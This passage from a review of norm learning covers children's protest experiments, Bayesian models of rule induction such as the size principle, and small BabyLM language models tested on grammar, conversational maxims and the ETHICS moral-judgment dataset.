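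To test the effect of a mismatch, Brandl and colleagues used a rule that children already knew. They showed 37 three- to five-year-olds a model street with a traffic light, where a toy child announced that she was going to cross the road. When she crossed at a red light, only five children (14 percent) said anything, one of them in normative language. When the light was green but she walked across the yard instead of the road, 15 children (41 percent) spoke up, six of them in normative language. When the researchers acted out the daxing game with miniature figures for 32 other children, 47 percent protested in normative language, about the same rate as in the original study, so telling the story with toy figures doesn't explain why so few objected to the red light.

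So a mismatch between words and actions is enough to make some children say "wrong" or "have to", which weakens the 2008 results. It can't explain the 2011 results, since Max said only "Now, I have that" before he acted. The red-light scene also shows that silence is weak evidence that a child doesn't know a rule, because nearly all the children had answered questions about the traffic-light rule correctly. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, only 16 of 46 children aged three to six protested when an adult did something morally wrong, but 17 of the 30 who stayed silent looked uneasy or angry. Protest rates therefore probably understate how many children have learned a norm.

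Deference to adults doesn't easily explain why children enforce rules they made up themselves, as they did in Wolf and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues also argue, in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, that children respect conventions and not just authority. In their study, three-and-a-half-year-olds gave up their own choice more readily for a norm than for another person's preference. One of the people who told them about the norms and preferences was a child, but at six she may have seemed like an authority to them.

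A study of Turkish toddlers by Tunçgenç and colleagues gives some support to the idea that children are helping. The children used normative language as often when a puppet couldn't play properly because its hands were tied as when it seemed unwilling, which suggests that "You must play it like this" can be advice. However, if corrections in games were only help, they should follow the same pattern as other help. In the 2012 experiment, children corrected inefficient actions equally in both groups but corrected game mistakes more in their own group.

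*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) offers a more general alternative, which is that people and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises. A child who has just seen an action would like to see it again, and adults have often rewarded her for copying them, so she could object to Max without any idea of a rule. Heyes adds that people of all ages confuse what is common with what is right. After hearing that most of a group listened to one kind of music, children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, with explanations such as "that's not allowed".

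Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results of the 2011 experiment, in which children had seen the same action whether the adult was confident or improvising. Heyes can answer that children have been rewarded more for copying confident adults in the past, and the experiment doesn't rule this out, because nobody knows what the children's parents had rewarded. If Heyes is right, children learn a norm from one example only after years of reward for copying, and those years should count as part of the data. If children are born with mechanisms specifically for learning norms, as some theorists believe, they may need much less prior experience. Schmidt and Rakoczy place most theories between these positions and complain that many are too vague to test against one another.

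Other critics set a stricter standard for what counts as a norm. Brinck's *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so experiments with games reveal little about how children learn social norms. Brandl and colleagues reply that children do enforce these rules on others, sometimes by physically stopping the puppet. But they doubt that the children meet the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, which requires that people follow a norm partly because they believe others expect them to. They treat protest as evidence, but not proof, that a child understands norms. They would also look at how children hold adults to rules. For example, a girl might point to the clock when her mother comes to turn off the light before eight.

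### Tests in other societies

Until recently, nearly all studies of whether children enforce conventional norms tested children from middle-class families in Europe and North America. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, including city dwellers in Argentina, Germany and India, herders in Kenya, and the Haiǁom of Namibia, who lived as hunter-gatherers until recently. Half the children learned to sort blocks by shape and half by color. Each child who served as an observer then watched one child who had learned the same rule and another who had learned the other.

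Children intervened about 3.5 times as often when the other child was using a different rule, and they intervened more often in this case in all eight societies. The researchers had expected the smallest effect among the Haiǁom, whose children intervened the most. The five rural groups gave orders much more often than they mentioned rules, whereas city children did both about equally. An experiment that counted only normative language would therefore underestimate how much rural children enforce norms. Of the 188 children who received an intervention, only 20 switched to the observer's rule right away.

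These children had learned their rule from a video in which they were told "This is how you play this game", and had then practiced it, so the experiment doesn't show whether children in all eight societies would infer a rule from one silent demonstration. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity* (2020) also compared eight societies and found that children's responsiveness to new norms developed similarly in all of them. In the sorting game, children from Leipzig, where the institute that developed the puppet method is located, intervened least. The German protest rates may therefore be low by international standards, at least for rules that adults teach explicitly.

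## Bayesian models of learning rules from few examples

A single demonstration of a game fits many possible rules, but three-year-olds settle on one and enforce it. Researchers can use Bayesian models to calculate how much a learner should conclude from so few examples, given its prior expectations. Those who apply these models to moral rules have mostly been responding to an argument that part of morality must be innate.

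### The argument from poor moral input

Most people think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but may not push a large man off a footbridge into its path to save the five. These judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. To judge this way, a person has to keep track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery. Lopez's *Learning Moral Rules* (2018) summarizes an argument by the legal scholar John Mikhail, who finds it implausible that anyone acquires this ability through instruction or learning and concludes that humans have an innate moral faculty.

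Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and others argue that children need innate help to learn moral rules. They model the argument on Noam Chomsky's view that children hear too little speech to work out its grammar without such help. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, reject the conclusion about moral rules but accept much of the evidence for it. Outside the law, people rarely spell out everything a rule covers, and when young children get explicit moral instruction, it is usually something like "no!" or "don't!"

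A toddler may get tens of thousands of corrections a year, but that number alone doesn't answer the argument. If each correction fits both a simple rule and a subtle one, more corrections like these won't tell her which rule is right.

Even some researchers who model moral learning accept that children must bring something to the task. Kleiman-Weiner (2019), in *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, writes that if the input is poor, "something else inside the mind must make up the difference". He suggests this is the ability to infer other people's intentions, beliefs and desires from their actions, which is useful for much besides morality.

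### The size principle

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, reply that a few ambiguous examples can support a subtle rule. Their argument comes from research on word learning. Lopez, one of the paper's authors, describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word applied to Dalmatians. Those who heard it applied to one Dalmatian took it to mean dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three took it to mean only Dalmatians. Nobody had told them that other dogs didn't count, but three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if the word meant "dog".

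The same reasoning works for rules. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule h after the learner has seen examples D is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting those examples if h were the true rule:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) × P(h).

Suppose the examples are violations, drawn independently and at random from everything the rule forbids. If the rule forbids |h| equally likely kinds of situation, each example has probability 1/|h|, and n examples have probability

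P(D | h) = (1/|h|)^n,

provided that the rule forbids all of them. If it permits even one, the probability is zero. When a narrow rule and a wide rule both fit, the narrow one therefore gains by a factor of |wide|/|narrow| with every example. This result is the size principle.

The house has four rooms and five kinds of people, which makes 20 situations. A cousin staying there hears three complaints about shoes, all about the child wearing them. One possible rule forbids shoes only to the child, which covers 4 situations. Another forbids them to everyone who lives in the house (parent, child and grandparent), which covers 12. Under the wide rule, only a third of complaints should be about the child, so each complaint favors the narrow rule by 3 to 1. If the cousin began with even odds, she should be 75 percent sure of the narrow rule after one complaint, 90 percent after two, and 96 percent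 after three (odds of 27 to 1).

A strong initial expectation can slow this learning. If she had started out thinking the wide rule was nine times as likely as the narrow one, she would be only 75 percent sure of the narrow rule after three complaints.

Suppose a cousin hears complaints about a child wearing shoes, but none about a grandparent doing so. The cousin can infer that the grandparent may wear shoes without being told. A learner that only discarded rules contradicted by an example could never choose between a rule that bans shoes for the child alone and one that bans them for the grandparent too, because every complaint about the child fits both rules.

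### How the examples are chosen

The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of the rule's violations. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) states this assumption. If the cousin spent the afternoon following the child around, she could only have heard complaints about the child, whichever rule was true. The complaints would then be equally probable under both rules and should not change the odds.

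Real corrections are closer to the second case. The corrections Dahl counted were all reactions to the toddler's own behavior. A child who treated her own corrections as a random sample of violations would conclude that most rules apply only to her, so she has to take into account how the examples reach her.

Children take some account of how examples are chosen, at least when they infer preferences. Partington and colleagues describe a study in which someone picked blue flowers out of a box that held mostly red circles. Three- and four-year-olds concluded that the person liked blue flowers. This was a reasonable inference, because a random draw would probably have produced mostly circles.

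### Doing and allowing

Many moral rules forbid people to bring about an outcome but not to let it happen. Nichols and colleagues call such rules act-based. For example, an act-based rule forbids tracking mud onto the carpet, while a consequence-based rule also forbids leaving mud there after somebody else has tracked it in. The consequence-based rule forbids everything the act-based rule does and more, so if all the examples are of people tracking mud in, the size principle favors the narrower, act-based rule.

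In the 2016 experiments, adults inferred an act-based rule from a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome. The size principle alone gives only modest support for this inference, because one example shifts the odds by the ratio of the two rules' sizes, which was 3 to 1 in the shoe case. The participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw the violation.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, argue that people may learn that expectation, though it could also be innate. Most rules people encounter are act-based, so they could come to expect new rules to be act-based too. A learned expectation about what kind of rule a new one will be is called an overhypothesis. In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, then had to work out a new one. Those who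 had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second study, learning three consequence-based rules had more effect than learning one. In the third, participants read examples of either laws that punish people even for accidents or act-based laws. Those who read about accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

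A simple model shows why three rules should count for more than one. Suppose a learner starts out considering every possible proportion of consequence-based rules equally likely. After seeing one consequence-based rule, it should expect the next rule to be consequence-based with probability 2/3. After three, the probability is 4/5. But if it had already seen 100 act-based rules, three consequence-based ones would raise the probability only from about 1 percent to 4 percent. The adults in these studies had seen far more than 100 act-based rules. If three consequence-based rules noticeably changed their expectations, they were probably treating the experiment's rules as separate from the ones they already knew.

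The studies show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, since an innate bias could be just as easy to shift. If the expectation is learned, one example is enough to teach an adult a new rule only because of all the rules the adult learned earlier.

In *Rational rules*, Nichols (2021) extends this approach to other features of morality, including the assumption that whatever no rule forbids is allowed and the belief that some norms hold everywhere and others only for some groups. He thinks people infer how widely a norm holds partly from whether others agree with it. May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* illustrates this with an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month. When she sees films in which July is in summer, she can conclude that each claim is true for its own hemisphere. The four- and five-year-olds who stopped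 enforcing a rule after seeing one child depart from it may have been using disagreement in a similar way.

May accepts much of this account but points out that people often wrong one another by failing to act, as with unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can say that people learn these wider rules when they see someone blamed for an omission. But adults seldom notice what a child has let happen, so a lack of complaints about it is weaker evidence for a narrow rule than the size principle implies.

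### Rules for one group or for everyone

A learner also has to work out whom a rule applies to. Some psychologists think people automatically tie norms to groups. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, children heard that imaginary creatures called Hibbles ate one kind of berry and others called Glerks ate another. Most children aged 3 to 12 said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries.

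Partington and colleagues tested whether people also use the size principle. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon, so the groups did not differ in behavior. A video then picked out four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, and labeled each one "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too. The researchers varied the violators' group's share of the population. If ribbons were forbidden to everyone, four violators in a row from a group that makes up 20 percent of the island would be a striking coincidence, but four from a group that makes up 80 percent would not. If people instead tied norms to groups automatically, there would be no reason for the group's size to matter.

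They ran a similar experiment with 120 children aged five to eight. The table compares how often people extended the rule to the other group with the predictions of a Bayesian model that starts with even odds.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Unbiased model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

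Adults extended the rule more often when the violators came from a larger group, as the size principle predicts. So did the seven- and eight-year-olds, according to an analysis of their answers about all the characters. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone. When the violators came from the small group, 66 percent of the younger children's judgments extended the rule to the other group, compared with 38 percent of the older children's. But when the children stated the rule in their own words, even the younger ones' answers depended on the size of the group.

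Both adults and children chose the inclusive rule more often than the unbiased model predicted. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior that favors inclusive rules, possibly an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. A learner needs such a prior to infer an inclusive rule when all the examples come from one group, because the size principle then always favors a rule for that group alone.

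A single prior doesn't fit the adults' answers, however. To get from under 1 percent to 28 percent, the model would need prior odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of an inclusive rule over a narrow one. To get from 29 to 48 percent, it would need odds of only about 2 to 1. People may differ in their priors. Some participants may also not have treated the four violators as a random sample, since the experimenters had chosen whom to point out, and so given little weight to the size of the group.

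### Learning how much people care about one another

These experiments involve one rule at a time. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model a learner who works out how everyone in a society weighs other people's interests. In their model, people give moral weight to six things: themselves, their kin, their group, people in general, individuals with whom they exchange favors, and members of a wider cooperative community. How much person i values the welfare of person j is

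a(i, j) = φ(i, j) + Σ w(i, p) × f(p, i, j).

Here, f is 1 if relationship p holds between i and j and 0 otherwise, w is the weight that i gives to that relationship, and φ covers any personal attachment that the relationships don't explain. A separate calculation balances i's own welfare against everyone else's. The learner infers the weights from choices that help one person at another's expense, assuming that people usually choose what they value more.

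Two features of the model reduce the data it needs. First, it describes each person's concern for others with six weights rather than a separate value for each other person, so a society of 20 people has 120 values to learn instead of 380. If a girl knows that her neighbor puts family first, she can predict how he will treat a nephew she has never met. Second, the learner assumes that members of a group have similar weights and estimates each group's average along with the individual weights, so every choice it sees one member make is evidence about the rest.

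The researchers simulated this for 20 people in two groups, with a learner that mostly saw its own relatives and group. They examined its estimates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observed choices. It quickly learned the values of its relatives and group but remained very uncertain about the other group. It was also slow to work out which individuals were exchanging favors. Five hundred choices is many more than one demonstration, but the learner used them to learn about several values and many people at once. The simulation shows that this kind of learning is possible in principle but does not test whether children do it.

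The model treats adopting values as a separate step from inferring them. The learner moves its own weights toward those of people it cares about. It also adjusts them when it becomes attached to someone its principles would not lead it to value, so affection for one outsider can raise the weight it gives to everyone in that person's group. May argues that *Rational rules* leaves out this kind of change. American attitudes toward gay people shifted in every age group within a few decades, and he attributes much of this shift to people learning that relatives and friends they already loved were gay, rather than to new examples of a rule. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later drew on the 2017 model to learn from human moral judgments how self-driving cars should behave.

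### Learning several norms by watching

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) tested a learner in a simulated world where agents eat apples that stop growing back if a river gets too dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's land and a duty for cleaners to clean the river. The learner, a newcomer, watched them for 300 time steps and considered 68 possible norms.

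The newcomer assumed that everyone was pursuing their own interests within a shared set of norms. It calculated how good each action would be for an agent bound by a given norm, and treated better actions as more likely. When it saw an agent pass up apples on a neighbor's land for no selfish reason, it became more confident that a norm forbade taking them.

The Bayesian newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, while methods that learn norms as habits, without representing them as rules, take millions. The Bayesian method needs much more computation at each step, though. The newcomer also had trouble learning that farmers have a duty to pay the cleaner, and gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time, and the newcomer apparently mistook a duty that was hard to fulfill for one that didn't exist.

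The newcomer's more common mistake was to infer norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had accepted 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. For example, because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was very dirty, and concluded that moving was forbidden at such times. It also judged each norm separately, so it could accept a duty to clean at 40 percent dirt based on behavior that a duty to clean at 30 percent already explained.

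Three-year-olds also infer too many rules, as they did after watching a stranger play with junk, though not necessarily for the same reasons. So a learner can draw conclusions from very little data and still be wrong about most of them.

Rarely observed norms were also less likely to persist. In a second experiment, six agents died of old age and were replaced by newcomers who had to learn the norms by watching. A ban on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived only 50 steps. Duties that applied to one role tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because newcomers had at most two agents in that role to watch.

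None of these experiments tested how an agent comes to care about norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built in a penalty for breaking any norm the agent believed in, and say that designers can often do the same for machines. The 300 steps therefore measure only how much data the agent needed to learn which norms hold.

### Where the candidate rules come from

The main objection to all these models is that the modeler supplies the candidate rules. Partington and colleagues' learner chooses between two rules, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learner weighs six principles, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner considers 68 norms. None of these learners has to work out what an intention is, or how doing something differs from letting it happen. Someone who thinks morality is innate can say that these lists already contain the knowledge whose origin is in dispute.

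The result depends heavily on which rules are on the lists. Suppose the cousin had considered all 2^20 possible shoe rules equally likely, and the three complaints were about the child in three different rooms. A rule that forbids shoes only to the child and only in those three rooms covers three situations, so it would be (4/3)^3, or about 2.4, times as probable as the rule that covers the child in all four rooms. Without a prior that favors simpler or more general rules, the size principle always gives the highest probability to the rule that covers only what the learner has already seen.

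The usual reply is that the candidate rules don't have to come from a specifically moral faculty. Lopez thinks some social capacities are plausibly innate but also serve other purposes, and that they could be enough when combined with general statistical learning. For example, children need to tell intentions from accidents to understand almost anything people do. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that sensitivity to their six principles could be innate or learned from a richer set of possible concepts. The second option would require more data, since the learner would have to find the principles before it could weigh them. For machines, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the prior over norms. The text used to train that model would then count toward the data needed to learn each norm.

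This reply weakens the argument that children couldn't learn subtle moral distinctions from what they see and hear, but it doesn't show that they do learn them this way. Much of the experimental evidence comes from adults, who have had decades to acquire their expectations about rules, and the youngest children in the island experiment did not follow the size principle when they judged individual cases. May suggests that artificial intelligence could be used to test Nichols's theory. If machines could not learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that might count as evidence against it.

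## Language models trained on as many words as a child hears

Children learn moral rules from a limited number of words, and researchers can easily impose the same limit on a language model. Since 2023, entrants in the yearly BabyLM challenge have competed to train the best model within such a limit. The competition mainly tests knowledge of language, but its results are also some evidence of how much text a learner needs to acquire the concepts that norms involve. A few researchers have also tested these small models on norms directly.

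### How the challenge works

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train their models on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small). *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words. At two to seven million words a year, a child hears 10 million in one and a half to five years. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

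*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results of the 2025 round. The organizers' larger corpus has 29 million words of family talk from CHILDES, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from movie subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million from other conversations. Entrants may use different text if they stay within the word limit. Since 2025, the organizers have also limited total exposure, counting repeats, to ten times the word limit, which usually means ten passes through the corpus. Extra passes had improved scores in 2024, which favored teams with more computing power, and the organizers thought it implausible that a child would hear everything dozens of times.

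Most of the tests compare probabilities. BLiMP, a test of grammar, checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence like "The shoes are wet" a higher probability than an ungrammatical one like "The shoes is wet." EWoK, short for Elements of World Knowledge, tests whether a model can match contexts with what follows from them. For example, "The shoes are in the box" should be more probable after "Ana put her shoes in the box" than after "Ana took her shoes out of the box." Other tests check whether a model can keep track of objects as they move, predict how long people take to read a word, and learn words in the order children do. For another set of language-understanding tasks, entrants first fine-tune their models, training them further on up to 10,000 labeled examples per task.

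The 2026 round of the competition added a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate competition that drew 18 teams and tested language understanding, cognitive modeling and knowledge of Chinese characters.

### Grammar and world knowledge

Entrants submitted 32 models in 2025. On BLiMP, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On EWoK, most entries scored between 50 and 55 percent, where guessing would give 50.

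The 2026 entries show the same gap. The table gives percentages from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (Meyer, 2026), which compared two new models with two standard designs. The middle columns show how GPT-2, one of the standard designs, improved when trained on ten times as much text.

| Test | Chance | GPT-2, 10 million words | GPT-2, 100 million words | Best of four models, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
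| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 65.2 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Properties of concepts (COMPS) | 50 | 51.8 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Tracking objects | 20 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| Everyday physical actions (PIQA) | 37.5 | 35.1 | 36.6 | 40.2 |

Other 2026 results are similar. The best English BLiMP score that *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports from the public leaderboard in May was 80.75 percent. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that ran its own research program and trained the model that led the 10-million-word leaderboard in overall score on September 8. The ten entries the paper lists scored 67 to 73 percent on grammar but only 36 to 41 percent on everyday physical actions, which is close to chance.

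Small differences on some of these tests mean little, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK and object tracking as supplementary because their scores seem noisier. But noise would not keep nearly every entry this close to chance. A more likely explanation is that every sentence provides evidence about grammar, while people rarely say that a box is empty after taking the shoes out, especially when everyone can see the box. Velasco and Roque report in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025) that simpler texts helped models with language, while more complex texts helped with world knowledge and object tracking.

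To apply "no shoes indoors", a learner has to work out who is indoors and what is on their feet. A model trained on as many words as a child hears can learn the grammar of the rule and still do little better than chance at this kind of inference. So text-only models seem to need most of the extra data to learn the concepts and facts that norms depend on.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

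A large language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues considered using it in place of fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computing, but concluded that it does not emerge reliably from so little data. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 round, still lists in-context learning as an open problem.

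Charpentier and colleagues offer an explanation involving induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. If a prompt contains "To dax, push the block" and later repeats "To dax", an induction head makes "push" more likely. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A BabyLM entry is allowed to process at most a billion words, including repeats.

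This matters for norms because children can learn the rule of a game from one demonstration. A small model that can't use examples in its prompt has to change its weights to learn a new norm, which usually takes many more examples. If the figure of 2.5 billion tokens held for every text-only learner, a child would need more than 200 years to hear enough words to learn from examples in this way. Three-year-olds can already do it, so the ability must come from something other than the number of words they hear, such as innate biases or years of watching and copying people.

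The figure may not apply that widely, since a different network or training method could develop the ability sooner. The organizers were also considering language-understanding tasks, not norms. Still, the figure suggests that some of the text a large model trains on goes toward learning how to learn from examples, which comparing word counts doesn't account for.

### Norms of conversation

"I live on the moon" is a grammatical answer to "Where do you live?", but it breaks a norm of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described several such norms, which he called maxims. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models distinguish answers that follow the maxims from answers that break them.

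Askari and colleagues adapted a 1996 test by Surian and colleagues in which children heard a puppet ask a question and two others answer it, then had to pick the puppet whose answer was silly. Askari's team used GPT-4 to create 2,250 short dialogues from the test's 25 items, then checked and edited them. A model passed an item if it gave the appropriate answer a higher probability per token than the other answer. The team tested four model designs at each BabyLM budget, along with OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens. The table shows the proportion of items passed, averaged over the four designs for each BabyLM budget.

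| Maxim | 10 million | 100 million | OLMo-1B | Children aged 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Avoid redundant information | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Be truthful | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Be relevant | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Be polite | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Across all five maxims, the small models scored between 0.50 and 0.70, OLMo-1B scored 0.79 and the children scored 0.86. Training on ten times as much text helped most with judging how much information to give and made almost no difference to politeness. Training on 30,000 times more text than the larger budget raised the politeness score by only another three points.

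This method may work worst for the maxim of politeness. In one of the original items, the question is "Do you like my dress?" and the rude answer is "I hate it." People say "I hate it" often enough that a model could assign it a high probability and still be right about how people talk. The children had to say which answer was wrong, while the models' scores depended on which answer was likely. Schmidt and Rakoczy separate these two senses of "norm," and a model that learns to predict text is directly trained only in the statistical one.

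The comparison with children is also rough. The children's scores come from only eight participants, who answered five items for each maxim and could hear the speakers' voices. OLMo-1B is small by current standards, so its politeness score doesn't show that large models lack this norm. Askari and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 matched people at understanding implied meanings in Chinese dialogues. The results do show that models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears score well below six-year-olds on norms that children practice every day.

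### Feedback and dialogue

Children also get reactions to what they say. In 2025, the organizers added an Interaction track, in which a larger model could teach a smaller one. In each of the 20 rounds of their own example, the small model continued pieces of text, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model corrected its continuations. The small model then trained on the corrected text and on comparisons between each correction and its own attempt.

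In the winning entry, by Martins and colleagues, the small model wrote stories and a Llama model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues report that fewer than a million tokens of this interaction gave gains comparable to training on 100 million tokens, particularly in the coherence of the stories and in tracking objects. But the entry averaged 37.6 over all the official tests, compared with 37.3 for the organizers' teacher example and 43.5 for the best of the organizers' models trained on ordinary text. No Interaction entry beat the models in the Strict track, and the organizers dropped Interaction as a separate track in 2026, although entrants may still use a teacher.

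In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) came closer to how children learn by training a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, then on 18,000 preference comparisons. Each comparison paired a child's real reply to a caregiver with a random reply from elsewhere. The model's accuracy at identifying the real reply in new pairs rose from 64.3 to 68.4 percent. A baseline model without this training scored 58.1 percent. Grammar scores barely changed, and the score on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, stayed at 50 percent.

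They also tried training with four kinds of reward, including one for replies similar to a larger model's and one for replies that a larger model rated highly. All four slightly lowered accuracy on the same test. They describe an earlier experiment in which Nikolaus and Fourtassi rewarded a model for sentences that a parent would be unlikely to question. The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but its scores on grammar tests did not consistently improve.

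In these experiments, feedback mostly changed what the models tended to say and did little to improve their knowledge of grammar or the world. Eighteen thousand comparisons is about as many corrections as a toddler would get in half a year at the rate Dahl observed. But a toddler can connect a correction to the muddy floor in front of her, while the small model had only what it had learned from text, which included little about things like floors.

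### A small model tested on moral judgment

One BabyLM entry seems to show that 10 million words are enough for good moral judgment. In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) trained two models, Bebeshka (16 million parameters) and Zlata (66 million), on that many words. They tested both on ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. For instance, a model has to judge whether an excuse for not walking someone's dog is reasonable. The table compares their scores with those of two much larger models, which Proskurina and colleagues took from Hendrycks and colleagues. The chance level is for Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring method.

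| Task | Chance | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3 | Bebeshka | Zlata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 56.7 | 15.2 | 64.6 | 50.7 |
| Duties | 6.3 | 60.3 | 15.9 | 71.4 | 49.6 |
| Virtues | 8.2 | 53.0 | 18.2 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| Well-being | 50 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 50.3 |
| Commonsense morality | 50 | 90.4 | 73.3 | not tested | 53.3 |

Bebeshka appears to beat both large models on the first three tasks, but the scores are probably not comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit on those tasks only if a model got every item in a group of related items right. With four yes-or-no items in a group, guessing succeeds one time in 16, or 6.3 percent. Proskurina and colleagues call their measure simply "accuracy", and they seem to have scored each item separately, because Zlata's 50.7 on justice and 49.6 on duties are close to the 50 percent that guessing would give on single items. On virtues,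 only one of the five traits offered for each scenario fits, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 80 percent of the time, and both small models scored below that.

If Bebeshka did get 64.6 percent of single justice items right and its errors were independent, it would get all four items in a group right about 17 percent of the time. For duties, the figure would be 26 percent. These estimates are rough, because errors on related items are unlikely to be independent, but they put Bebeshka far below RoBERTa-large. The two scoring methods match on well-being, where a model has to say which of two situations is more pleasant. Bebeshka scored 69.0 on that task, slightly above the 67.9 that Hendrycks and colleagues got by averaging word vectors, a method that ignores word order.

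Bebeshka also had much more moral instruction than its small corpus suggests. Proskurina and colleagues fine-tuned it for ten passes on each task but don't give the number of labeled examples. If they used the whole training sets, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, it was trained on about 82,000 examples: 21,791 for justice, 18,164 for duties, 28,245 for virtues and 13,738 for well-being. At Dahl's rate, a child would take about two years to receive that many corrections of every kind. Zlata had only 15 examples in its prompt and scored close to chance on four of the five tasks, as we would expect of a model too small to learn in context.

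The original ETHICS results are more informative about data. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large share an architecture and learned from the same moral labels, but RoBERTa-large had about ten times as much pretraining text. It averaged 68.0 percent over the five tasks, and BERT-large averaged 56.1. As with the classifiers trained on children's talk, models learned more from the same moral labels when they had more data for learning concepts. The kind of model also mattered, since word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens did worse than a BERT model trained on 3 billion.

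### What limiting the words leaves out

BabyLM models learn under conditions unlike a child's. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that the best entry in the 10-million-word track in 2025 used no child-directed speech. An earlier winner's training text was about 10 percent child-directed speech. Most of the models they reviewed went through their text three to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organizers had argued that people can keep learning from memories of what they have heard, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organizers gave no evidence for this. A model's success with as many words as a child hears therefore doesn't show that a child could learn the same thing from those words alone.

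A model can also learn to violate norms from the corpus. Choshen and colleagues cite an analysis that found more toxic and hateful sentences in the BabyLM corpus than in the text used for larger models such as BERT, and they released a cleaned version for 2026. A model trained only to predict text learns from these sentences as it does from any others, without the scolding a child might get for repeating an insult.

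Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model that scores 50 percent on EWoK may need more words, or it may need to see and handle the things the words describe. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded from the lives of individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text did. The training data left out the video images, which would have shown what the words were about.

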